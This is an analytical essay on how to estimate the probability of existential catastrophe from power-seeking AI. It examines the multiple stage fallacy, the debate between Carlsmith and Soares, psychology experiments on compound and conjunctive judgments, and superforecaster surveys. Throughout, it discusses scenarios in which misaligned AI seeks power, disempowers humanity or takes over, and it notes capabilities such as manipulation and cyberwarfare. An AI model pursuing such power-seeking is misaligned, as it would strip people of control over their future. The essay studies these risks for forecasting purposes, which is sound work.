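Knowing the rule doesn't guarantee a good answer. An analyst who updates only half as much as the evidence warrants would answer roughly 50, 66, 70, 70 and 70 per cent, which multiply to 11 per cent. Yudkowsky suspects that such partial updating is common even among statisticians. We change our minds less when we imagine Trump winning four stages than we would if we had watched him do it.

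Soares made the same complaint about Carlsmith in *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* He argued that if the first one or two surprising steps on a list written in advance happen, some underlying force is probably driving all the steps, and the person who wrote the list probably had some insight into it. The later conditional probabilities should then be much higher than they looked at the start.

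Carlsmith accepted part of this. He had been thinking of revising his credence in disempowerment, because the worlds where misaligned AI does a trillion dollars of damage and the worlds where it takes over may overlap more than he had allowed. For illustration, raising that credence from 40 to 60 per cent would raise his total from 5.1 to 7.7 per cent. He also named factors that could link the steps, including a sudden leap in AI abilities and general incompetence in civilisation's response.

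But he saw little causal reason for alignment to be hard in the same worlds where AI arrives early or governments react badly. The best link he could find between those steps was that Yudkowsky might be "right about stuff in general". That link is about whose theory to trust, but it affects credences in the same way as a causal one. If someone's theory predicts five surprising things and the first three happen, we should have more confidence in the other two, even if nothing physical connects them.

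The dependence can also be negative, and then multiplying the unconditional probabilities makes the estimate too high. Suppose two steps each have a probability of 50 per cent, but the second falls to 20 per cent if the first happens, because a serious accident frightens people into taking precautions. Multiplying the unconditional probabilities gives 25 per cent, but the probability that both steps happen is 10 per cent.

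Soares and Carlsmith disagree about whether AI accidents would have this effect. Soares thinks society would waste the warning, citing the coronavirus pandemic, which he expected to lead to neither a worldwide ban on risky virus research nor a lasting system for making vaccines quickly. Carlsmith found that example fairly compelling, but he also pointed to the strong reactions to Chernobyl and Three Mile Island, which were much smaller disasters. Soares also doubts that such a warning will come, because he thinks few AI systems could do a trillion dollars of damage without also being able to kill everyone. If he is right, most worlds that pass the damage step also pass the disempowerment step, and the dependence between the two steps is strongly positive.

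### Routes that are not on the list

Multiplying the probabilities of the steps gives the probability that the outcome happens through all of them, which leaves out any route that skips a step. Trump didn't need all six of Silver's stages, because he won so many delegates in the fifth that there was no convention fight in the sixth. *Being Half-Rational About Pascal’s Wager is Even Worse* describes this omission as a common trick of argument, in which someone lists the conjunctive probabilities but not the disjunctive ones, which lowers the total.

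Carlsmith doesn't think he left out much. Almost any story in which AI takes over includes vast damage and the loss of human power, so those steps are hard to avoid. He gives a few exceptions. Scientists might build a dangerous system out of curiosity when nobody has a strong incentive to, a developer might release one by accident, or alignment might be easy and people might fail at it anyway. He doubts that such cases make up more than half of the risk of takeover.

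Even if missing routes made up half of the total risk, Carlsmith's estimate would only double, from about 5 per cent to 10. Soares's estimate was 77 per cent, so missing routes can explain only a small part of the disagreement unless Carlsmith has badly misjudged how dangerous the world remains when one of his steps fails. Soares got most of his figure from the listed premises and added only some probability for other routes.

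### Answers that avoid the extremes

Many people hesitate to say that anything uncertain is more than 90 per cent likely. If an analyst never gives a step more than 90 per cent, the highest estimate they can reach is 59 per cent (0.9⁵) with five steps and 35 per cent with ten, even for an event that is certain to happen. If each step really has a conditional probability of 99 per cent, the correct estimates are 95 per cent for five steps and 90 per cent for ten.

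To reach a total of 90 per cent, the analyst would have to give each of five steps about 98 per cent, or each of ten steps about 99. Such high probabilities sound reckless to anyone who has read that people tend to be overconfident. Arbital points out that without a prediction-market price behind it, 90 per cent for Trump's last stage would have looked like typical overconfidence. A sceptic who wants a low total can exploit the analyst's reluctance to give such high probabilities by asking for more steps.

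Soares argued that people who try to look reasonably uncertain about each of *n* steps will drift towards a total of 1 in 2ⁿ, which is about 1.6 per cent for six steps and 12.5 per cent for three. Carlsmith's estimate of 5 per cent lies between these figures, close to their geometric mean of 4.4 per cent. Soares worried that the estimate came mostly from the number of steps.

Carlsmith's estimates don't fit this suspicion well. If he had simply drifted towards 50 per cent for each step, cutting the chain from six steps to three should have raised his total about eightfold. Instead, it fell slightly, from 5.1 to 4.6 per cent. Knowing the first total may have influenced the second, but the number of steps doesn't seem to have determined either.

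Soares's answers show the effect more clearly. He had given the three-step version 77 per cent, and he then tried the six-step version to check his figures. Choosing numbers off the cuff, he gave the six premises 85, 100, 90, 95, 95 and 100 per cent, which multiply to 69 per cent. Part of the drop came from lowering the alignment premise from 95 per cent to 90. The rest came from splitting the claim that misaligned systems would disempower humanity on a catastrophic scale, which he had given 95 per cent. The longer chain divided it into damage, disempowerment and catastrophe, and he gave the first two 95 per cent each and the third 100, for a combined 90. Soares took the lower total as a sign that he, too, had failed to correct fully for the fallacy.

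Avoiding extreme answers makes the final estimate too low when the true conditional probabilities are near one, and too high when some of them are near zero. For example, if two steps each have a true probability of 1 in 1,000, an analyst who never goes below 10 per cent will report at least 1 in 100 for an outcome with a true probability of 1 in a million. We therefore need to know which steps the analyst has pulled towards the middle, and from which side, before we raise or lower the result.

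### The case for multiplying

Having many steps is not an error in itself, because the chain rule of probability is an identity that holds for any number of steps. One forum commenter jokingly called the belief that the rule is false the "multiple stage fallacy fallacy". The commenter thought Yudkowsky and Soares had identified real mistakes, such as treating optional steps as required and failing to condition each step on the earlier ones, but that readers remembered only the fallacy's name.

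The same commenter gave an example of good conditioning, which considers how a team dealt with earlier problems as well as whether it did. Suppose a team of AI developers notices a problem and fixes it, then does the same with a second and a third. The team caught each problem only after it occurred, so its record should make us less confident that it will prevent a fourth before it does any harm, even though we might take the three fixes as a sign of competence. A team that had prevented the first three problems would deserve more confidence.

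Carlsmith replied to Soares that some claims do require many things to happen. His example was a prediction that you will win the lottery and then, on New Year's Day, be struck by lightning while a shark is eating you. Anyone who judged this as a single vivid story might well forget how much it requires, and listing the parts is the right way to evaluate it. He thought that arguments have a "true conjunctiveness", and that an analyst should show all of it without adding any. He thought even the shortest version of his own argument needs at least two claims, that AI arrives and that we all die as a result, and he considered three steps close to the minimum.

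He also suggested a remedy for missed correlations. If some underlying factor links the steps, the analyst should make it a premise. In Silver's case, the premise might have been "Trump is a very effective campaigner". The analyst estimates how likely the premise is, works through the steps once assuming it is true and once assuming it is false, weights the two results accordingly and adds them. The calculation with the high and low worlds reached 30 per cent this way. Within each world, the probability of each step did not depend on the earlier ones, so we did not have to imagine being surprised four times in a row.

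Yudkowsky called Jeff Kaufman's estimate of the chance that cryonics would work an especially bad case of the fallacy. (Cryonics is the practice of freezing people after death in the hope that future technology can revive them.) In *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (jefftk 2016), Kaufman replied that he had conditioned every probability on the earlier ones and had said so in a footnote. For instance, he thought it unlikely that a computer simulation of his brain would be too expensive, because a world that could scan his brain would almost certainly have cheap computing. He had looked for other ways cryonics could work and found none with a probability above a fraction of a per cent. He had also wanted cryonics to work, and had decided in advance what probability would persuade him to sign up.

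Kaufman conceded that it is hard to imagine a string of surprises and update on them fully, and he trusted such estimates less because of this. He also conceded that his first attempt had included so many "other" categories that the chance of failure for some unlisted reason came to 75 per cent. He had since corrected this by checking the parts against the whole. For example, people who give a 50 per cent chance each to war with Russia, war with China and war with anyone are contradicting themselves unless they think the two wars would only happen together.

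Kaufman's evidence that multiplication works came from business. Companies that sell online estimate how many people will see an advertisement, how many of those will click on it and how many of those will buy. He reported that multiplying these rates predicts sales fairly well, and much better than guessing the final rate directly. But a company can count thousands of visitors at each stage, and its rates are already conditional because it counts only the people who got that far. Carlsmith had no such counts for any of his six steps, so the business example supports multiplying the rates but gives little evidence about how well this works when the inputs are guesses.

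Direct estimates can be biased too. In a discussion of Carlsmith's report, one forecaster described using chains of up to four steps on political questions, because people tend to overestimate the chance of dramatic events. When a border clash makes war feel close, asking about each step between the clash and the war usually lowers the estimate. If that forecaster is right, a chain that gives a lower answer than intuition may be correcting a bias. We can't tell which answer is wrong just from the difference between them. That requires cases where the true answer is known, as in experiments.

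As a different check, Soares proposed also writing a conjunctive case for the opposite conclusion. Carlsmith's report did restate his argument in terms of survival, but Soares pointed out that in this version survival follows if any one premise fails, so it favours survival just as strongly as the original. Soares instead listed what humanity might need to survive until 2070: at least twenty years to prepare, a fairly easy technical problem, and a research culture that takes alignment seriously and is competent at it. He gave these conditions probabilities of 50, 75 and 60 per cent, only to show the form of the argument, and multiplied them to get a 22.5 per cent chance of survival.

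Carlsmith found the exercise helpful but doubted that survival needs all three. For example, a moderately competent research community might solve an easy problem, and humanity might survive with less than twenty years to prepare. Still, writing both lists exposes the same kind of inconsistency that Bar-Yam and Bar-Yam found among the seventeen candidates. An analyst who assigns 50 per cent to every item will get 1.6 per cent for a disaster with six steps and 1.6 per cent for survival with six requirements. That leaves 97 per cent unaccounted for, so either the lists omit most of the ways disaster and survival can happen, or the analyst's answers are too close to 50 per cent.

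### Correlations between reviewers

Open Philanthropy asked a number of people to review Carlsmith's report, and he published their comments and probabilities in *Reviews of “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* An analysis posted on the forum LessWrong in 2023 used these probabilities to look for links between the report's six premises. The correlation was positive for 13 of the 15 pairs of premises, meaning that reviewers who gave one premise a higher probability also tended to give the other a higher one.

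If each correlation were equally likely to be positive or negative, independently of the rest, at least this many would be positive about 0.4 per cent of the time. But all 15 come from the same small group of people, so one or two reviewers who gave high numbers throughout could make most of them positive. Soares had also given 95 per cent to each of two broad claims, so the analysis had to spread each figure evenly over two or three of the six premises. That made his answers uniformly high and probably strengthened the correlations. The analyst said that the test deserved almost no trust and served mainly as an illustration.

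Even if people's answers to different steps correlated perfectly, that wouldn't show that any of them had conditioned badly. Suppose two groups estimate the five steps in the high and low worlds. Members of the first group know which kind of world they are in, so those in a high world answer 90 per cent for every step and those in a low world answer 10 per cent. Their answers correlate perfectly, and all of them are right. In the second group, nobody knows which kind of world they are in, and everyone answers 50 per cent for every step. Their answers show no correlation because they don't vary, yet each member's overall estimate is too low by a factor of more than nine.

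To test for bad conditioning, we would have to question people individually. We could ask each person how likely it is that alignment is hard, then how likely disempowerment is if alignment is hard and if it isn't. Someone who gives the same answer to the last two questions, but also says that careless institutions would make both problems worse, has probably failed to condition.

The correlations do matter to a reader who can't tell which reviewer to believe. A reader who trusts them all equally should multiply each reviewer's probabilities together and then average the products. Averaging the probabilities for each premise first and then multiplying would give a lower figure, as it did with Bates's survey, because reviewers who give one premise a high probability tend to give the others high probabilities too.

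The reader's conditional probabilities should also rise along the chain, because each premise that comes true is a reason to trust the reviewer who thought it likely. The 2023 analysis compared this to betting against the stock market. A trader who loses money on three unrelated companies on three successive days should hesitate before a fourth bet, even with a fresh argument for it, because the market has been right three times. People usually estimate AI risk because somebody else thinks it is high. If the first few steps happen as that person predicted, a sceptic has reason to give more weight to their view of the remaining steps, even without understanding why the earlier predictions succeeded.

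### The same mistake in disjunctive arguments

Suppose a pessimist lists ten routes to disaster and gives each a probability of 10 per cent. If the routes are independent, the chance that at least one of them leads to disaster is:

1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.65

But the ten routes may share a cause. Suppose they can be open only if AI developers are careless, which has a 20 per cent chance, and that each route then independently has a 50 per cent chance of being open. Each route still has a 10 per cent chance, as the pessimist said, but the chance that at least one is open is just under 20 per cent, because all ten are closed in the other 80 per cent of cases. If the ten routes are one route described in ten ways, the chance is only 10 per cent. Dependence can also raise the total. If no two routes could be open together, the ten probabilities would add up to 100 per cent, and disaster would be certain.

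The 65 per cent here is the complement of the 35 per cent that an analyst gets from ten steps capped at 90 per cent each. Blocking all ten routes is also a chain of ten steps, and a pessimist who assumes that each has an independent 10 per cent chance of failing multiplies ten factors of 90 per cent to get the chance of survival. Every objection to long chains of steps to disaster therefore applies to long lists of dangers as well. The pessimist may forget that a developer who has blocked nine routes is probably good at blocking routes. The list may include dangers that wouldn't cause disaster by themselves. And someone reluctant to give any route less than 10 per cent will report a 65 per cent chance of disaster, even when the ten routes are independent and have a 1 per cent chance each, which makes the total less than 10 per cent.

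This reverse fallacy can be harder to catch because people seldom write the numbers down. They say that the case for disaster is disjunctive and let the listener assume that so many dangers must add up to a large risk. Carlsmith, by contrast, published six probabilities that critics could dispute one by one.

Some pessimists argue that two dozen things will change between testing an AI and the point when it becomes too powerful to correct, and that developers can't expect to handle all of them on the first attempt. If developers had an independent 95 per cent chance of handling each change, their chance of handling all 24 would be 29 per cent. To reach 90 per cent overall, they would need about 99.6 per cent on each. By the same reasoning, nobody could have built a program that draws good pictures, since it has to get hands, birds, colours and composition right. Such programs exist because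 those abilities come largely from the same training. But early image generators drew hands badly, and their developers could look at the results and try again, whereas the pessimists describe an AI that nobody could correct after a failure. Shared training is a reason not to treat the 24 chances as independent, but it doesn't show that a first attempt would succeed.

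## What do experiments show about judging events in parts?

Since the 1970s, psychologists have studied how people judge combinations of events. They used cases where they could calculate the right answer or check whether people's answers obeyed a rule of probability. They found errors in both directions, so the error to expect in an AI risk model depends on how its author built and worded it.

### Bets on compound events

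In Bar-Hillel's *On the subjective probability of compound events* (1973), people chose between a gamble on a single chance event and a gamble on a combination of several. Their choices suggested that they started from the probability of the individual events and adjusted too little when judging the combination. They overestimated the chance that every event in a series would happen and underestimated the chance that at least one would.

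People whose guesses stay too close to the probability of a single event can pick the worse bet. Suppose five wheels each have an 85 per cent chance of stopping on green and a 15 per cent chance of stopping on red. All five stop on green 44 per cent of the time, and at least one stops on red the other 56 per cent. Someone whose guess for five greens stays close to 85 per cent will bet on them over a fair coin toss, although the coin is more likely to win. Someone whose guess for at least one red stays close to 15 per cent will choose the coin, although it is less likely to win.

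People who judge a whole chain of events by feel will therefore tend to overestimate the probability of whichever outcome the speaker presents as a series of likely steps. They will tend to overestimate the risk if they hear six likely-sounding steps to disaster, and the chance of survival if they hear that survival needs six things, each fairly likely. Multiplying the probabilities on paper removes this particular error because the calculation replaces the guess about the whole.

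### Vivid scenarios

People sometimes rate a combination of events as more likely than one of its parts, although it never can be. Tversky and Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, named this error the conjunction fallacy. They described a woman called Linda, an outspoken philosophy graduate who as a student had cared deeply about discrimination and social justice. They asked 142 undergraduates whether she was more likely to be a bank teller, or a bank teller who was active in the feminist movement. Eighty-five per cent chose the second answer, although every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. They argued that people judged how well each answer fitted Linda, and that adding feminism improved the fit.

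The students might have taken "bank teller" to mean a bank teller who wasn't a feminist. But when Tversky and Kahneman changed the wording to "a bank teller whether or not she is active in the feminist movement", 57 per cent of a new group still rated the combination higher. When they asked people to choose a bet instead of judging a probability, 56 per cent made the mistake, though later experiments with clearer wording found that betting didn't make the mistake less common. Among graduate students who had taken several statistics courses, 36 per cent made it.

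Expertise didn't prevent this error either. Tversky and Kahneman gave 103 hospital doctors descriptions of patients and asked them to rank possible symptoms by probability. On average, 91 per cent ranked the combination of a likely and an unlikely symptom as more probable than the unlikely symptom. Nearly all the doctors confirmed they had understood each symptom as one of several the patient might have.

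The experiments closest to AI forecasting compared estimates from separate groups. In 1982, one group of students gave an average probability of 2.2 per cent to a flood drowning more than 1,000 people somewhere in North America the following year. Another group gave 3.1 per cent to a Californian earthquake causing such a flood. Tversky and Kahneman also questioned 115 participants at a forecasting congress in Istanbul, most of them professional analysts. One group gave a probability of 0.14 per cent to a complete break in diplomatic relations between the United States and the Soviet Union. Another gave 0.47 per cent to a Russian invasion of Poland and a break in relations. The second estimate was more than three times the first, although the two events together can't be more likely than the break alone.

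A detailed account of an AI takeover may therefore seem more probable than the bare claim that AI takes over. The same may be true of a detailed account of a rescue, in which an early accident frightens governments into a treaty that gives researchers more time. Tversky and Kahneman warned that judging by scenarios makes a plan's success seem more likely than its failure, even when the two are equally probable, because a careful plan can fail in many ways that each look unlikely. By that reasoning, someone who pictures a laboratory's safety plan working stage by stage will tend to trust it too much.

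Writing out the steps, as Carlsmith recommended, guards against the fallacy, since a product of probabilities can't exceed any of its factors.

Tversky and Kahneman also suspected that people who hear a cause and an effect together are influenced by the probability of the effect given the cause. An analyst needs this conditional probability for the second step of a chain, and it does no harm once it is multiplied by the probability of the cause. But people may not estimate it well. In experiments, people who estimated P(A), P(B) and P(B | A) have given numbers that can't all be true. For example, estimates of 60, 30 and 80 per cent would make "A and B" 48 per cent likely, which is more than the 30 per cent for B. An analyst who writes down only the conditional probabilities in a chain can't catch this mistake, because there is no separate figure for B to check them against.

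The flood result has two possible explanations. The students who heard about the earthquake may have estimated too high, or those who heard only about the flood may have estimated too low because they didn't think of earthquakes.

### Causes missing from the list

Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978), in *Fault Trees*, studied that error using trees with four to eight main branches for the event "a car fails to start". In one comparison, a group of people saw a full tree, with branches such as the ignition system, the fuel system, vandalism and "all other problems". They imagined 100 cars that wouldn't start and divided them among the branches. A group of mechanics did the same with a tree that lacked three of the branches. The cases that belonged to those branches should all have moved to "all other problems", but *Fault Trees* reports that people were "quite insensitive" to what was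 missing.

Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, tested three explanations for the error. People may fail to think of the missing causes, they may be unsure which category a cause belongs to, or they may trust that whoever drew the tree included everything important. The error arose mainly because the missing causes didn't come to mind, and unclear categories made it worse. Participants had firm ideas about what a credible tree should look like, but trust that the tree was complete didn't explain the error.

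In *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment*, people who knew more about the subject were more accurate and less biased, but they still failed to adjust fully for the missing branches. Nobody has experience with AI takeover comparable to a mechanic's experience with cars.

These results imply that an estimate based on a list of routes to disaster is likely to be too low. They are a reason to suspect that the percentage point or two Carlsmith would add for catastrophes outside his six premises is too small, although he did look for exceptions. The same error affects lists of ways to survive. A pessimist who examines four ways to survive, finds each one implausible and concludes that humanity is almost certainly doomed may have given too little weight to the ways nobody has thought of.

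### Naming and splitting

The car experiment also showed that people gave a branch more importance when they saw it as two separate branches. Adding detail to the tree as a whole, or to some of its branches, had only small effects. Tversky and Koehler (1994), in *Support Theory*, developed a general account of how descriptions change probabilities. In their theory, people attach a degree of "support", written s, to each description of an event and compare it with the support for the alternative:

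judged probability of A = s(A) / (s(A) + s(B))

Support depends on how an event is described. "Homicide" and "homicide by an acquaintance or by a stranger" cover the same deaths, but the second usually has at least as much support because it brings particular cases to mind. Spelling out an event therefore raises its judged probability, and spelling out the alternative lowers it. In *Probability Judgment in Medicine*, Redelmeier, Koehler and colleagues tested doctors with brief descriptions of patients and found that doctors also discount possibilities that nobody names.

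Suppose, using invented numbers, that "AI disaster" has a support of 1 and "no AI disaster" a support of 3. The judged probability of disaster is then 25 per cent, but it can change without the person judging it learning anything new about AI. If naming three kinds of disaster raises the first figure to 1.5, the probability rises to 33 per cent. If instead naming several ways of avoiding disaster raises the second figure to 4.5, the probability falls to 18 per cent.

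In Tversky and Koehler's experiments, the probabilities people gave for an event happening and not happening added up to 100 per cent. Someone who says 33 per cent for disaster will therefore say 67 per cent for no disaster, so checking that the two answers add up won't reveal the effect of the wording. The effect appears with three or more possibilities, because the probabilities people give to the separate parts of an event tend to add up to more than the probability they give to the whole.

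The theory predicts that a pessimist who names ten kinds of disaster but leaves "things go well" as a single phrase will arrive at a high total probability of disaster. It predicts a low probability for a chain like Carlsmith's if the analyst considers, at each step, a list of ways that step might fail to happen. If six such lists each lowered a step's probability by a tenth, the product would fall by almost half. A longer list may still improve an estimate by reminding people of real possibilities.

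The number of categories also matters. Fox and Clemen (2005), in *Subjective probability assessment in decision analysis*, found that people's probabilities lean towards equal shares for all the categories in front of them. They suggested that people start by giving every category the same probability and then adjust too little for what they know. *Interior Additivity and Subjective Probability Assessment of Continuous Variables*, which looks for ways to reduce the bias, uses a model that mixes a person's support for an event with an equal share. With *n* categories and a weight *w* on the person's own view, such a mixture looks like this:

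judged probability = w × (own view) + (1 − w) × 1/n

Suppose someone believes catastrophe has a 10 per cent chance, and let *w* be 0.7. With two categories, "catastrophe" and "no catastrophe", they will answer 22 per cent for catastrophe. With five categories, one of which is catastrophe, they will answer 13 per cent. If three of the five are kinds of catastrophe, their answers for those three will add up to 25 per cent.

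Each of Carlsmith's premises is a yes-or-no question, so an equal split gives each answer 50 per cent. Fox and Clemen's result is therefore some experimental evidence for Soares's suspicion that people drift towards even odds at every step.

It is unclear how strong the drift would be in a survey about AI. *Revisiting Partition Priming in judgment under uncertainty* repeated an experiment by Fox and Rottenstreich (2003) on the same bias. It was a registered report, meaning that reviewers approved the design before the researchers collected their data. The results supported the effect, but it depended more on context than expected.

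### The superforecasters' answers

Superforecasters are people with a strong record of accurate predictions. Open Philanthropy recommended a contract of $231,000 with the forecasting company Good Judgment to have a group of them review Carlsmith's report. In September 2022, 21 superforecasters, including ten classed as AI experts, answered his questions on their own. They then discussed the questions on a shared platform, where other superforecasters joined them, and everyone could revise their answers until a final round in May 2023. Carlsmith published the results in *Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*

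| Premise, by 2070 | Median, September 2022 | Median, May 2023 | Carlsmith |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feasibility | 67.5% | 80% | 65% |
| Incentives | 85% | 90% | 80% |
| Alignment | 50% | 58% | 40% |
| Damage | 30% | 25% | 65% |
| Disempowerment | 13.5% | 5% | 40% |
| Catastrophe | 76.5% | 40% | 95% |
| Product of the figures above | 0.9% | 0.2% | 5.1% |
| Overall figure given | 0.3% | 1% | 5% |

In May the superforecasters gave higher probabilities than Carlsmith to the first three premises and much lower probabilities to the last three. Their low total comes from the last three, so faster AI progress alone would barely change it. Setting feasibility and incentives to 100 per cent raises the product of the May medians only from 0.21 to 0.29 per cent.

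The May medians multiply to 0.2 per cent, but the median answer for the whole chain was 1 per cent. This doesn't mean that anyone contradicted themselves, because a product of medians can differ greatly from the median of the products. Suppose three people judge a chain of two steps:

| Forecaster | Step 1 | Step 2 | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 90% | 10% | 9% |
| Ben | 10% | 90% | 9% |
| Cleo | 10% | 10% | 1% |
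| Median | 10% | 10% | 9% |

The medians of the two steps multiply to 1 per cent, but the median of the three forecasters' own products is 9 per cent. If Cleo changes both of her answers to 90 per cent, the median for each step becomes 90 per cent, and the two medians multiply to 81 per cent. The median of the three products is still 9 per cent.

The September answers show the same thing in real data. Twenty of the 21 superforecasters gave a number for all six premises. If we multiply each person's answers, the median of the 20 products is about 0.14 per cent, whereas the product of the medians is 0.9 per cent, more than six times as high. Between September and May the product of the medians fell by about three-quarters, while the median overall answer roughly tripled. The product of the medians is therefore a poor guide to what a typical superforecaster believed about the whole chain.

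The mean of the 20 products is about 1.5 per cent, much higher than the median, but three people account for nine-tenths of it.

The overall answers aren't an independent check on multiplication, because most people seem to have got them by multiplying. Of the 18 who gave a single overall number in September, 15 were within about a factor of two of the product of their answers for the separate steps. Of the other three, one had answered under two definitions of strategic awareness, and Carlsmith averaged the results. Another gave 5 per cent overall, but their six answers multiply to 0.007 per cent. The third gave 15 per cent, but their answers multiply to 0.4 per cent.

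In the last two cases, the overall figure is the same as the person's answer for disempowerment. These two people may have given the unconditional probability of disempowerment instead of its probability given the earlier premises. Multiplying such an answer by the earlier ones counts the same doubts twice and makes the product too low. This would be one of the errors that worried Yudkowsky and Soares, but two people out of 21 are weak evidence about how common it is. The survey asked everyone whether their product differed from the probability they would have given directly, and in which direction. That question works best for people who judge the whole before they see the product.

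### A different question, a higher number

Good Judgment also asked the superforecasters to suppose that AGI exists by 2070 and estimate the probability that, by 2200, losing control of it would have driven humanity extinct or drastically curtailed its future potential. The median estimate was 6 per cent, six times the overall figure for Carlsmith's chain.

The second question takes AGI as given, whereas the first includes the chance that nobody can build APS systems in time. This difference explains little of the gap, since dividing 1 per cent by the 80 per cent for feasibility gives only 1.25 per cent. The second question also leaves out some of Carlsmith's conditions, such as strong incentives and a trillion dollars of damage, so it covers more ways a disaster could happen.

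It also allows 130 more years. The superforecasters' medians put the chance of AGI at 12 per cent by 2043 and 40 per cent by 2070, so most of the futures in which it arrives by 2070 have it arriving after 2043. In those futures, fewer than 27 years would be left for everything in Carlsmith's chain to happen. (The 40 per cent for AGI is only half of the 80 per cent they gave for APS systems. Carlsmith notes that the definitions differ, but wonders whether they differ enough to explain so large a gap.)

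Some of the increase may also come from asking for a single judgement instead of six, as critics of long chains would expect. We can't tell how much, because the deadline, the starting assumption and the definition of the disaster all changed as well. A proper test would randomly assign half of the forecasters to estimate the probability of an event by a set deadline directly, and the other half to estimate the probability of each step leading to that same event by the same deadline.

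Carlsmith lowered his confidence somewhat, accepting that if higher forecasts would have made him more worried, lower ones should make him at least a little less so. He did not move far towards the superforecasters, because their written arguments had mostly failed to persuade him and he had already allowed for many thoughtful people worrying less about AI than he does. He was also less inclined to defer to them on the last premise, which asks how bad it would be for humanity to lose power permanently, because he saw it as largely a question of ethics. Replacing their 40 per cent for that premise with his 95 per cent raises the product of the May medians from 0.2 to 0.5 per cent.

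He was also unsure how far the superforecasters' record carries over to long-range questions. A garage can count how often a flat battery stops a car from starting, and a psychologist can calculate the odds of a bet, but nobody can count how often civilisations that build superhuman AI lose control of it. We therefore can't measure how far any of these biases has moved an AI estimate, or tell whether they cancel out.

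If 2070 arrives without a catastrophe, that will favour a forecast of 1 per cent over one of 5 per cent by a factor of only 1.04 (0.99 / 0.95). It will favour either forecast over Soares's 77 per cent by a factor of about four. People will be able to score forecasts about feasibility, incentives and damage much sooner, but a forecaster who gets those right could still be badly wrong about whether humanity would recover from the damage.

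## If one step fails, is the danger over?

The probabilities of Carlsmith's six premises multiply to about 5 per cent, which leaves a 95 per cent chance that at least one premise is false. But a false premise defeats only one argument for existential catastrophe from AI. Catastrophe could still come another way, so the 95 per cent is not humanity's chance of escaping it. Similarly, a house with no gas leak could still burn down if lightning struck it.

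The reference entry on the EA Forum gives the general form. A disaster D might happen if conditions C1 and C2 both hold, or if condition C3 holds:

D = (C1 and C2) or C3

If C1 fails, whether the disaster happens depends on C3. Multiplying P(C1) by P(C2 | C1) therefore gives a lower bound on the probability of D, provided the inputs are right.

Carlsmith calls his estimate a lower bound, even for catastrophes in which AI systems seek power before 2070. For instance, a system that lacks one of the three APS properties might seek power anyway. He would add a percentage point or two for cases like this. Neither the estimate nor the addition covers people who use AI to do harm, or misaligned systems that cause a catastrophe without seeking power.

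He describes the other 95 per cent in two ways, only one of which is reliable. In an appendix, he reverses the premises, so that each is a claim that a step toward catastrophe doesn't happen. He concludes that we have about a 95 per cent chance of avoiding "scenarios like the one discussed in the report", which follows from his figures. But when he introduces the reversed premises earlier, he sums them up as "we'll be fine". Applying the 95 per cent to that phrase assumes that every other AI catastrophe has zero probability.

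### The risk in the other 95 per cent

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, found a similar gap in scientific safety reports, such as those on whether the Large Hadron Collider could threaten humanity. Let X be the catastrophe and A the event that the report's argument is sound. The report gives only P(X | A), while the public wants to know P(X):

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

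In their example, a report puts the chance of disaster at one in a billion. Suppose there is a one in a thousand chance that the report's argument has a serious flaw, and a one in a thousand chance of disaster if it does. The overall probability of disaster is then just over one in a million, about a thousand times the report's figure. Nearly all of that probability comes from the possibility that the argument is flawed.

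The same identity applies if A means "all six of Carlsmith's premises are true". P(A) is then 5.1 per cent, and P(X | A) is 1 because the sixth premise is that the catastrophe happens. "Not A" has a probability of 95 per cent, compared with a tenth of a per cent in the one-in-a-billion example, so even a modest risk of X given "not A" adds several percentage points to P(X).

We can divide "not A" according to which step fails first. A step's failure branch is the set of futures in which that step is the first to fail, and the branch's residual risk is the probability of catastrophe within it. Every future in which the chain breaks belongs to exactly one branch, so we can add the branches together without counting any future twice. For example, a future with both weak incentives and easy alignment belongs only to the incentives branch, because incentives come earlier in the list.

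Let s₁ to s₆ be the probabilities of the six steps, each conditional on the earlier ones, and r₁ to r₆ the residual risks. Then:

P(X) = s₁s₂s₃s₄s₅s₆ + (1 − s₁)r₁ + s₁(1 − s₂)r₂ + s₁s₂(1 − s₃)r₃ + s₁s₂s₃(1 − s₄)r₄ + s₁s₂s₃s₄(1 − s₅)r₅ + s₁s₂s₃s₄s₅(1 − s₆)r₆

With Carlsmith's credences this becomes:

P(X) ≈ 0.051 + 0.35r₁ + 0.13r₂ + 0.312r₃ + 0.073r₄ + 0.081r₅ + 0.003r₆

His 5.1 per cent is the total risk only if every residual risk is zero. The next table shows what happens if all six branches have the same residual risk, using invented values for that risk.

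| Residual risk in every branch | Points added | Total risk by 2070 |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 5.1% |
| 1% | 0.9 | 6.1% |
| 5% | 4.7 | 9.9% |
| 10% | 9.5 | 14.6% |
| 20% | 19.0 | 24.1% |

A residual risk of 5.4 per cent is enough to double the estimate.

We can also calculate the residual risk that forecasters' estimates imply. Carlsmith's extra one or two percentage points, spread over the 95 per cent of futures in which at least one premise fails, imply an average residual risk of 1 to 2 per cent, counting only catastrophes that involve AI seeking power. Lifland put the probability that all six premises hold at 30 per cent and the probability of AI catastrophe by any route at 35 to 40 per cent. If both figures refer to the same deadline, his average residual risk is between 7 and 14 per cent.

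The correction matters much less for high estimates. The probabilities of Soares's three premises multiply to 77 per cent, leaving a 23 per cent chance that at least one fails. If the residual risk in those cases were 20 per cent, his total would rise only to 81 per cent, while Carlsmith's would rise almost fivefold. Two people who agree about the risk outside the chain can therefore still disagree about whether that risk is worth discussing.

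### If nobody builds the systems

The largest branch, at 35 per cent, covers futures in which nobody can build an APS system at an affordable cost by 2070. AI may still be extremely good at particular tasks in these futures, but no affordable system combines advanced capability, planning and strategic awareness.

A world without superintelligence could still contain dangerous machines. In *Some conceptual highlights from “Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk”*, Sotala (2018) points out that people worry about superintelligence because it could take over the world, so an AI with only the abilities needed for a takeover would be just as worrying. He calls these abilities "crucial capabilities" and discusses social manipulation, cyberwarfare and biological warfare. How skilled an AI must be in one of these areas to be dangerous depends on the world's defences. In the published chapter,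 Sotala adds that such capabilities could emerge anywhere between narrow AI and superintelligence.

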